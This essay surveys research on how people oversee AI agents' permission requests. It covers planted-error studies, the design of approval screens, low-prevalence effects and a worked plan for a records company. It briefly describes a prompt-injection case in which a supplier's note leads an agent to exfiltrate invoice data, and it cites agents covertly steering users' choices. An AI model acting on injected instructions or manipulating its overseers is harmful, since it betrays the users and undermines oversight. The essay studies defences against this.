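Detection rates alone don't show whether the manual period changed sensitivity or criterion. It may have changed neither and just led people to look at the display more often, since inattention was the main problem in the earlier experiments with these gauges. If so, the benefit would apply mostly to harmful actions an agent takes without asking.

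Manual work could help with queries for a different reason, because it gives the manager practice and shows her the current state of the job. She could copy and check one batch of client files herself before the agent does the rest. She would then know what a complete folder looks like and which files tend to cause trouble, and could check the agent's report against that knowledge when the agent asks to erase the server. The 1996 experiment followed people for only about 40 minutes after the manual period, so it can't show how often she would need to repeat this.

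## Experiments on how the question is worded and what is shown with it

Practice, rewards and planted cases are meant to change the overseer. A company can also change the wording of the query, the evidence shown with it and the replies it allows. How much this can help depends on how often competent people already catch an AI system's mistakes when they review its work.

### How often professionals catch planted errors

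In 2025 Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care physicians review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation. The physicians could edit each draft before sending it, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the drafts with errors on average, and that only one of the 20 corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

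Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant. The study can't confirm this, because every physician saw the same share of faulty drafts, and at 22% those drafts weren't rare. Some physicians might also have made the same mistakes without AI, for example by giving outdated vaccine advice because they hadn't read the latest guidance.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured false alarms as well as misses. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten scales from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had moved some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors in the analysis and with 10% of the AI's sound scores.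 They caught larger errors more often, disagreeing with 29% of those two points off and 55% of those four points off.

If we treat the experts as one person, the formulas for sensitivity and criterion give

d′ = −0.15 − (−1.28) = 1.13, and c = 0.72

The experts could tell correct scores from incorrect ones moderately well, but they were biased towards agreement even though the researchers had altered more than a quarter of the scores. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would have caught about 71% of the planted errors and disputed about 29% of the correct scores.

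### Enough context to understand the request

Roboticists have worked on this problem for over twenty years. *Robot, Asker of Questions* (Fong, 2003) describes a remotely operated robot that asks its operator for help with perception and thinking. In a user study, the dialogue helped people understand the robot's problems, and human help proved to be a limited resource.

Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009), in *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses*, studied what a robot should include when it asks a person for help. It can include a description of its surroundings, its best guess, how unsure it is, or what its sensors detect. The same researchers later described two experiments, one in which a toy robot asked about shapes and one in which a mobile robot asked where it was. In both, the same combination of information produced the most accurate answers, and it outperformed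 the combination experts had predicted would be best. Designers should therefore test their questions on people before relying on their own sense of what is clear.

*Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) reports the clearest numbers on the effect of wording. Its robots assembled IKEA tables and asked a person for help when they got stuck. In an online test, people saw a picture of the scene with the robot's request and chose which of five videos showed the right response. They chose correctly 21% of the time when the request was just "Help me", about the same as guessing, and 47% of the time when it followed a standard template, such as "Please hand me part 2". Accuracy rose to 64% when the robot chose the wording that a listener was least likely to misunderstand, such as "Give me the white leg that is on the black table". Requests that the researchers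 wrote by hand reached 94%.

In a live trial, 16 people worked on a separate assembly task and helped the robots only when asked. People who heard the more specific requests made no mistakes in 78% of their interventions, compared with 57% for people who heard only "Please help me".

The helper could not tell what the robot was referring to by "Part 2". A request to run a script named "setup" is unclear in the same way. However, these robots had already determined what they needed, so the helper only had to understand the request. An overseer who gets a permission query also has to decide whether the agent should do what it proposes.

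### The same facts, arranged around the consequence

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that as of April 2026, 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval during a task. Such a prompt usually shows only the next step, which may look harmless by itself. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file named "report.csv". The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so the user can spot the problem only by connecting the file to an earlier step and to the original instruction.

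Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four approval screens. The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from the approval rates, treating the 20 volunteers who saw each screen as one person.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | c | Median time |
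|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 s |

People who saw more evidence became better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, and also more willing to refuse. Most of the improvement came from the added facts. The last screen contained only information that was already in the log, but it highlighted the relevant steps and stated, just above the buttons, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The volunteer had to decide whether that broke the instruction.

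The benefit of this arrangement over the log is uncertain. After adjustment, volunteers' approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower for unsafe requests (95% interval from 19.7 lower to 3.8 higher) and 1.7 points lower for legitimate ones (interval from 10.9 lower to 7.5 higher). When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

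Plain wording is not enough without the context. Yan's prompts described the data, recipient or amount in everyday language, but people who reviewed every action approved 40% of those that went beyond the task.

The loss of legitimate work matters more when unsafe requests are rare. If only 1% of requests were unsafe and the approval rates in the table stayed the same, then among 1,000 requests, showing the last screen instead of the short description would stop about 3 more of the 10 unsafe ones and block about 58 more of the 990 legitimate ones. That is about 19 needless refusals for each harmful action prevented, which is worthwhile if the action would erase a firm's records but not if it would misfile a note. The low-prevalence effect would probably change these rates.

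### When an AI writes the summary

Hossain's volunteers saw only correct statements of the consequences, but in real use software has to work those out first. The researchers built a monitor that relies on recorded actions, never on the agent's own account of them. It flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7, and returned "unknown" for the other 6. They warn that people may trust a confident but wrong summary too much, and they have not yet tested whether reviewers would notice one. They also cite an experiment in which a display helped people find errors in agents' records faster but increased their false confidence.

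A summary can mislead by leaving something out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI tools that write medical notes from recorded consultations. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. A second AI model usually checks such notes, so the researchers gave models of this kind the transcript with either a complete note or a copy with one fact removed. Across eight setups of this check, the models scored the incomplete copy lower only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When the copy instead contained an added or altered fact, they scored it lower 79% to 94% of the time.

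Fox and colleagues think the models miss omissions because an omission leaves no text in the note to flag. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the more sensitive of two methods caught only 37% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues report that physicians in a planted-error study by Biro's group caught omissions about as often as objective errors. But a reviewer can find an omission only if she has the original as well as the summary. Summaries written by people can also be incomplete. When Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes written by clinicians, every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered.

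An agent that chooses what to put in a query can therefore strongly influence the answer, even if it doesn't intend to deceive. One remedy is a fixed form that software fills in from its own records. For the manager's server, the form could list the folders the agent skipped, the files that would not open and the last time anyone saved to the old disk. If the agent never checked for unreadable files, the manager would see that entry left blank. This remedy is extrapolated from results for AI judges, and nobody has tested it on human overseers.

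### Judging before seeing the AI's view

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before they accept an AI's recommendation. Some of their 199 participants had to decide for themselves before they saw the recommendation, while others had to wait or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the recommendation and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose its approval screen by user satisfaction might reject the one that best prevents over-reliance.

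Dong's experts also scored each video before they saw the AI's scores. They later revised 21% of their ratings where the researchers had planted an error, and only about a sixth of those revisions moved towards the error. The AI therefore misled them in roughly 11 of 312 ratings. They revised about as rarely when the AI was right, changing 17% of their ratings. In a video on cell division, the narrator put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts had accepted this, but the AI correctly flagged it as an error.

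Judging first may have protected the experts from bad advice and made them resist good advice. The study can't establish either effect, because no group saw the AI's scores first. On the unaltered scores, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. Some of that improvement could have come from a second look at the video, since no group rated the videos twice without AI.

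Before she opens the agent's report, a manager could write down what would make erasing the server acceptable. The agent could also wait until she has given a first answer before telling her that it thinks the step is safe. This would be easy for someone who gets one query a fortnight, but it would add a lot of work for a reviewer who gets 50 a day.

### Questions that habit can't answer

The wording of a question can suggest its answer. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes an experiment in which interviewers mentioned objects that had not been in a scene and later asked witnesses about them. When the interviewer was human, witnesses who heard these false details were 40% less accurate in their recall than witnesses who did not. When a small humanoid robot followed the same script, the false details had no effect. An AI agent's questions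 might therefore mislead people less than a colleague's would. This is far from certain, because the witnesses had little reason to think the robot knew what had happened, whereas a manager knows that her agent has spent hours working with the files.

No study seems to have directly compared yes-or-no and open questions for AI queries, but there is a good argument against relying on yes-or-no questions alone. An overseer who is used to harmless requests can approve a yes-or-no request without reading it, whereas an open question requires her to at least report something. The Waymo car in Austin could have asked what the school bus's lights and stop arms were doing, instead of whether it had met a school bus with active signals.

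Answering even an open question can become a habit if the answer is nearly always "lights off". The question works better if the right answer varies from one harmless case to the next. For example, the agent could require the manager to enter the number of files on each server before the "approve" button works. She could not do that from habit, and software could check the numbers. But an easy question can also direct attention to the wrong thing. She could see that the file counts match and miss that three hundred documents had arrived empty.

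An open answer also leaves the agent to interpret what the person meant. It would be safer for the agent to ask her what she sees and then ask separately for a yes or no. If she reports that the stop arms are out and then tells the car to proceed, the contradiction is a reason to ask again.

### Checklists for rare emergencies

Surgical teams in a crisis, like overseers who get a rare query, know that something needs attention, but few of them have dealt with that kind of case recently. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies. Each team handled half of its emergencies with checklists and the rest from memory. The teams missed 6% of the critical steps with checklists and 23% without them.

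This is unusually strong evidence about rare, serious events, because the same teams worked under both conditions and the difference was large. But the evidence concerns steps that experts had already identified, which a checklist can remind people to take, and a checklist won't help them recognise a danger nobody foresaw.

Many failures of oversight involve a known step that someone skipped. A printed reminder to check the other altimeters might have helped some of Casner's pilots. The manager could use a checklist before she approves an erasure. She would open a few files from each folder, look for documents of zero size, ask whether anyone still uses the old server, and confirm that a backup exists. The checklist would be most useful to someone who hasn't done the job for months. A reviewer who saw the same list 50 times a day might start to tick the boxes without doing the checks, and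 the surgical simulations don't show how long the benefit would last.

### "I cannot tell" as an allowed reply

An overseer who can answer only yes or no has to guess when there is too little evidence to decide. One of Dong's experts accepted the explanation of cell division as essentially correct, as everyone else did, despite commenting that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

A third reply is most useful when it is cheap to find out more. Let p be the overseer's estimate of the chance that an action is bad, M the harm of a miss, and F the harm of a false alarm. Approving then has an expected harm of pM, and refusing has an expected harm of (1 − p)F. If a further check would settle the matter at a cost of K, she should reply "I cannot tell" whenever

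K < pM and K < (1 − p)F

Suppose a needless refusal wastes one afternoon of the manager's time, a wrong approval does as much harm as losing 100 afternoons, and a colleague could check the files in a quarter of an afternoon. She should then ask for the check whenever she puts the chance of a problem between 0.25% and 75%, which means she should almost never refuse or approve while she has a real doubt that somebody could resolve.

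No published study seems to have tested the reply "I cannot tell" with people who oversee AI agents. Some overseers might use it to avoid difficult decisions. Researchers could measure this by planting some queries that contain enough evidence for a decision and others that do not. "I cannot tell" would be the right answer only to the queries without enough evidence.

The reply also needs to lead to a next step. Hossain's monitor keeps "unknown" separate from "violation", but in the researchers' tests the system blocked both. Under this rule, one agent finished 83% of its legitimate tasks with complete records and 77% after the researchers removed part of the records. They suggest sending unknown cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. An overseer who can't tell either should be able to name what she needs, so that the agent can fetch it or pass the query to someone who knows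 more.

### What the agent should do while it waits

An agent should treat both "I cannot tell" and silence as "not yet". Tellex and colleagues' robots waited up to 60 seconds for help, then said "Never mind" and moved to another part of the table. People met 76 of the 102 requests in time. The robots had other useful work, so an unanswered request did not stop the whole job. Yan's prototype follows a similar principle. If its classifier fails or has low confidence, it prompts the user instead of running the action automatically.

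A system can hold actions back with little loss of legitimate work if it chooses well which ones to hold. In one set of Hossain's tests, an agent carried out unauthorised actions in 52 of 120 runs that contained an attack. When the monitor blocked violations and unknown cases, that fell to 6 runs. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104.

If the agent moves the whole staff to the new server while the manager is deciding, refusing becomes much more disruptive than it was when the agent asked. While it waits, the agent should do only work that would still make sense, or be easy to undo, if she refused.

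The facts may also change before she answers. A colleague might save a contract to the old server after the agent has finished copying, and an approval based on the morning's report would then destroy the only copy. Hossain and colleagues design their system to tie each approval to the exact action on the screen and to check again if its details change. But the files could change while the command stays the same, so the agent would also have to compare the two servers again just before erasing the old one. It could reduce the risk by making the old server read-only before it asks, if that wouldn't interrupt anyone's work.

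How long an agent can wait depends on the harm waiting does. The old server can run for another week at the cost of a week's hosting. A driverless car at a dark traffic light may block an ambulance within minutes, so it needs a fallback it can carry out without an answer, such as pulling over where it is safe.

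## A worked example of a rare-query system

Most organisations will fall between the manager with one agent and the reviewer with 50 queries a day. Suppose a records company runs 500 AI agents, each of which looks after one client's files. Each agent works alone, but it asks a person and waits for an answer before it permanently deletes something, sends files outside the company or changes who can open them. Each agent asks once every 50 working days, so the company gets 10 queries a day, or 2,500 in a working year of 250 days. The right answer is no for 2% of them, or 50 a year.

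The company is invented, and the miss rates below come from experiments on pictures. The results show how the quantities depend on one another but do not predict what a real company would see.

### One overseer per agent, or two for all

The company could send each query to the account manager who deals with that client. It would then have 500 overseers who each answer five queries a year and see a bad one, on average, once in ten years. An account manager knows the client well and may know, for example, that a lawsuit forbids the deletion the agent proposes. But she gets almost no practice at judging agents.

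If two overseers answer all the queries instead, each gets five a day and sees a bad one about every ten working days. At 20 minutes a query, this takes each overseer less than two hours a day. They could spend some of the remaining time doing the agents' kind of work by hand, much as reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts.

Pooling the queries means that the person answering them is asked often, but prevalence stays at 2%. Pooling may even strengthen the low-prevalence effect, because someone who answers 1,250 queries a year has much better evidence that nearly all of them are harmless.

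The pooled overseer also knows less about each agent's work. Even if she always covers the same 250 agents, each sends her a query only once every ten weeks. The volunteers tested by Hossain and colleagues were in a similar position, knowing only what the approval screen showed them. They scored 57% on comprehension with a short description of the action, 77% with the user's instruction and a full log, and 82% when the screen organized the same facts around the action's consequence. A good screen can therefore replace some of the lost knowledge, but it can't supply a fact that nobody recorded, such as the lawsuit. For that, the overseer needs an easy way to ask the account manager.

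Having several overseers vote on each query would not reliably fix the prevalence problem. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If three people are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

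p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. Voting helps if the overseers miss only 30%, but less than the formula suggests if rarity has made them all reluctant in the same way.

### Adding planted queries

The company can raise prevalence by planting queries that call for a no. If R real queries arrive each day, a share p of them is bad, and the company wants that share to be π, it must plant x a day, where

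(pR + x) / (R + x) = π, so x = R(π − p) / (1 − π)

Raising prevalence from 2% to 20% requires planting 10 × 0.18 / 0.8 = 2.25 queries a day. That is about 560 a year, or 280 for each overseer.

In the original experiment on rare targets, people missed 30% of them at 1% prevalence and 7% at 50%. If the overseers missed 30% of the real bad queries, 15 harmful actions a year would go ahead. If they missed 7%, the number would be 3.5, but that is optimistic because planting raises prevalence only to 20%. At 10% prevalence, people in the experiment missed 16%, which would let 8 harmful actions through. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, planted letters improved detection by only six to eight percentage points. A seven-point improvement on the 30% miss rate would still let 11 or 12 harmful actions through.

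Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment that resembles the company's plan more closely. On DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images for rewards, 20% of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in images with known answers, gave feedback after each one, and made either 20% or 50% of them cancerous. When the share was 50%, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells among the images that needed labels, although the prevalence there was still 20%. However, 20% is ten times the company's prevalence.

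The price is more false alarms. This table covers one year of real queries, 50 of them bad and 2,450 sound:

| Hit rate and false-alarm rate | Bad requests refused | Sound requests refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 0.5% | 35 | 12 | 74% |
| 90% and 5% | 45 | 123 | 27% |
| 90% and 10% | 45 | 245 | 16% |

Moving from the first row to the second stops ten more harmful actions but blocks about 110 more sound ones. The overseers may not notice how often they wrongly refuse real queries. If they also catch 90% of the planted queries, about 82% of all their refusals will be correct, but only 27% of their refusals of real queries will be.

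One overseer could check the other's refusals before they reach the agent. At a 5% false-alarm rate, she would have fewer than one refusal a day to check. About 27% of the requests she checked would be bad, so she would not face the low prevalence that caused the trouble. But if she wrongly overturned a tenth of the correct refusals, four or five harmful actions a year would go ahead.

The planting rate also implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The odds that a query is bad are 1 to 49 among real queries and 1 to 4 in the mixed stream, so planting multiplies them by about 12. A query that an overseer rightly gives a 50% chance of being bad in the mixed stream has only about a 7.5% chance if it is real. An ideal overseer who refused everything above 50% would therefore be acting as if a miss did 12 times as much harm as a false alarm. The right ratio depends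 on what is at stake, and 12 is too high for a misfiled note but far too low for the only copy of a client's records.

The company could avoid relying on her criterion by asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. Epping and colleagues corrected people's stated probabilities with a formula fitted to the known-answer images:

log[p′ / (1 − p′)] = a + b log[p / (1 − p)]

Here p is the stated probability, p′ is the corrected one, and a and b are the fitted numbers. The correction substantially reduced errors when the researchers applied it to a group's combined estimates. Software at the records company would have to undo the effect of planting on the odds, and could then compare the corrected figure with a threshold that depends on how much harm the action could do. It would need some planted queries where the correct answer is yes and some where it is no.

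### Measuring whether the overseers are any good

Each overseer meets about 25 real bad queries a year. Suppose one of them approves three, and the company later discovers all three. Her miss rate is 12%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 31%, so she could be excellent or dangerously poor. Her 280 planted queries would measure the same miss rate to within about 4 percentage points either way:

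1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 280) ≈ 0.038

This is another reason to pool. To be measured as precisely, an account manager with five real queries a year would need 56 planted queries for every real one.

The company also has to count false alarms, or an overseer could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Most of the evidence about false alarms comes from real queries, because 98% of them are sound and somebody will usually look into a refusal.

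A good score may still owe a lot to the software. Suppose a classifier's risk rating for each request appears on the overseer's screen. Gan and Gan propose testing the same people on new cases with known answers, both with their usual aid and without it, and also scoring the aid alone. In their model, independent sources of evidence add up when each is measured as d′ squared. The scores below are invented:

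| Who judges | Hits | False alarms | d′ | d′² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer with classifier | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 8.56 |
| Overseer alone | 65% | 5% | 2.03 | 4.12 |
| Classifier alone | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 6.18 |

The classifier scores 6.18 on its own but adds only 8.56 − 4.12 = 4.44 to the overseer's score. The shortfall of 1.74 could mean that both rely on the same evidence, or that she defers to the classifier when she knows better. If the screen shows only "pass" or "fail", the lost detail may also contribute. If their evidence were independent and fully used, the pair would score 10.30 and catch 94% of bad requests at the same false-alarm rate.

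The middle row shows that if the classifier broke down, she would catch 65% of bad requests instead of 90%. To find out how much of her unaided score comes from training, Gan and Gan would subtract the score of untrained people. They would also retest the classifier on fresh cases from time to time to detect a decline that might otherwise go unnoticed.

These tests need many cases. For someone who catches half the errors with 5% false alarms, Gan and Gan estimate that 100 bad cases and 100 sound ones give a standard error of about 0.25 for d′ and 0.8 for its square. Using 400 sound cases lowers the standard error of d′ to 0.16, because 100 would yield only about five false alarms from which to estimate the false-alarm rate. In the company's example, even 140 bad cases and 600 sound ones in each condition would leave a standard error of roughly 1.2 on the shortfall of 1.74, so a year of tests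 on one overseer could not distinguish that shortfall from zero.

Repeated tests could also show how fast her skill fades. The company would compare each score with the previous one and with a record of how much she had practised in between. It would then know how much skill to keep in reserve. In Gan and Gan's example, people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help, so they must start with 37% more skill than the minimum. Gan and Gan present all this as a proposal that has not been validated. The company should run the unaided tests only on planted cases, since hiding the classifier's rating on real queries would put clients' files at risk.

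### What planting costs

Overseers would spend about 190 hours a year on 560 planted queries, at 20 minutes each. Writing the queries may take much longer. The crime laboratory in Houston, Texas, slips fake cases into its analysts' work and aimed for about 70 a month in 2018, or 5% of its caseload. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues conclude in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (2019) that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. The records company would plant about two thirds as many cases, so it might employ nearly as many people to test its overseers as to do the overseeing. But text is easier to fake than blood samples, and the company could make many of its planted queries by changing one fact in an old query.

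Preparation can be expensive too. *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources* (Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues, 2023) follows a company with over 30,000 employees as it chooses a supplier of fake phishing emails, which test whether staff click on fraudulent links. The choice took staff time worth at least €50,000 before any email went out. The company had abandoned an earlier trial because employees' reports and questions overwhelmed its service desk. A test for two overseers would be far simpler to introduce.

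Planted cases can also damage trust. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, advises organisations against secret phishing tests, because people who discover them feel watched and start to see the security team as the enemy. But *Blind testing in firearms* warns that analysts may behave differently when they know which cases are tests, which may inflate their accuracy. The company can announce the programme but not the individual tests. It should reveal each planted query as soon as the overseer has answered. Otherwise she may refuse a real, alarming request, assume it was a test and not warn anyone that an agent has gone wrong.

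People also learn to spot tests. Houston's analysts spotted 51 of the 901 fake cases they completed, including 31 of 284 drug cases. Some had forms filled in too neatly for a police officer, and some fingerprints were "too good". One examiner correctly guessed that a gun was a plant because it "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for each fake they identify and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. It uses their reasons to improve later fakes. The reward made analysts much more alert to the programme, which is a drawback if the aim is to see how they normally work. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) adds that a small pool of test questions is a problem because workers see the same ones again and flag them.

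At the airport studied by Riz à Porta and colleagues, about a third of the planted images looked flawed or unrealistic. If a third of the company's planted queries were also obviously fake and an overseer caught all of those, a measured miss rate of 12% would mean she missed 18% of the convincing ones.

The hardest problem is that planted cases may not resemble the real ones that matter. The company can plant only dangers it has thought of, and the experiments with planted letters found no benefit for a kind of target that was never planted. Feedback may help with kinds that are planted only occasionally. In one of those experiments, only people who received feedback got better at finding the less frequently planted letter, although the difference between the two groups was not statistically reliable. The company should therefore plant many kinds of bad request and add a new kind whenever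 an agent causes harm in an unexpected way.

The planted requests should also be persuasive, because a real agent may argue well for a bad plan. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents were covertly assigned to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time.

### An order of steps

It may be tempting to start by letting account managers write standing rules, so that fewer queries need an answer. In Yan's experiment, however, people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they blocked less overreach than people who reviewed every action. The company would do better to start with who answers and what they see:

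| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Send all queries to two overseers, each with her own set of agents | Untested | Waymo pools its cars' requests but has published no error rates |
| 2. Show the client's instruction, the relevant history and the consequence | Tested on AI queries | Hossain's 80 volunteers, with half of the requests unsafe |
| 3. Plant a few queries to measure misses and false alarms | Tested on AI queries | Anthropic's planted commands, which measured misses only |
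| 4. Plant more, of many kinds, with immediate feedback | Tested elsewhere | Letters, luggage images and blood cells |
| 5. Have the other overseer check each refusal of a real query | Untested | The calculation above |
| 6. Test each overseer with and without the classifier | Untested | Gan and Gan's proposal |
| 7. Give an overseer who does badly some of the agents' work to do by hand | Tested elsewhere | People who monitored a simulated engine display |

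Step 3 comes before step 4 because the company doesn't yet know whether it has a problem. If it planted one query every two days, matching the Houston laboratory's rate of 5%, it would have 50 results after 100 working days. That would be just enough to distinguish a 30% miss rate from a 7% one, at least for the two overseers combined. Even this light planting would raise prevalence to about 7%, so the results might slightly understate how much the overseers missed before. If they already miss only 7%, heavier planting could prevent at most three or four harmful actions a year, and the company might reasonably decide that 560 planted queries are not worth the trouble.
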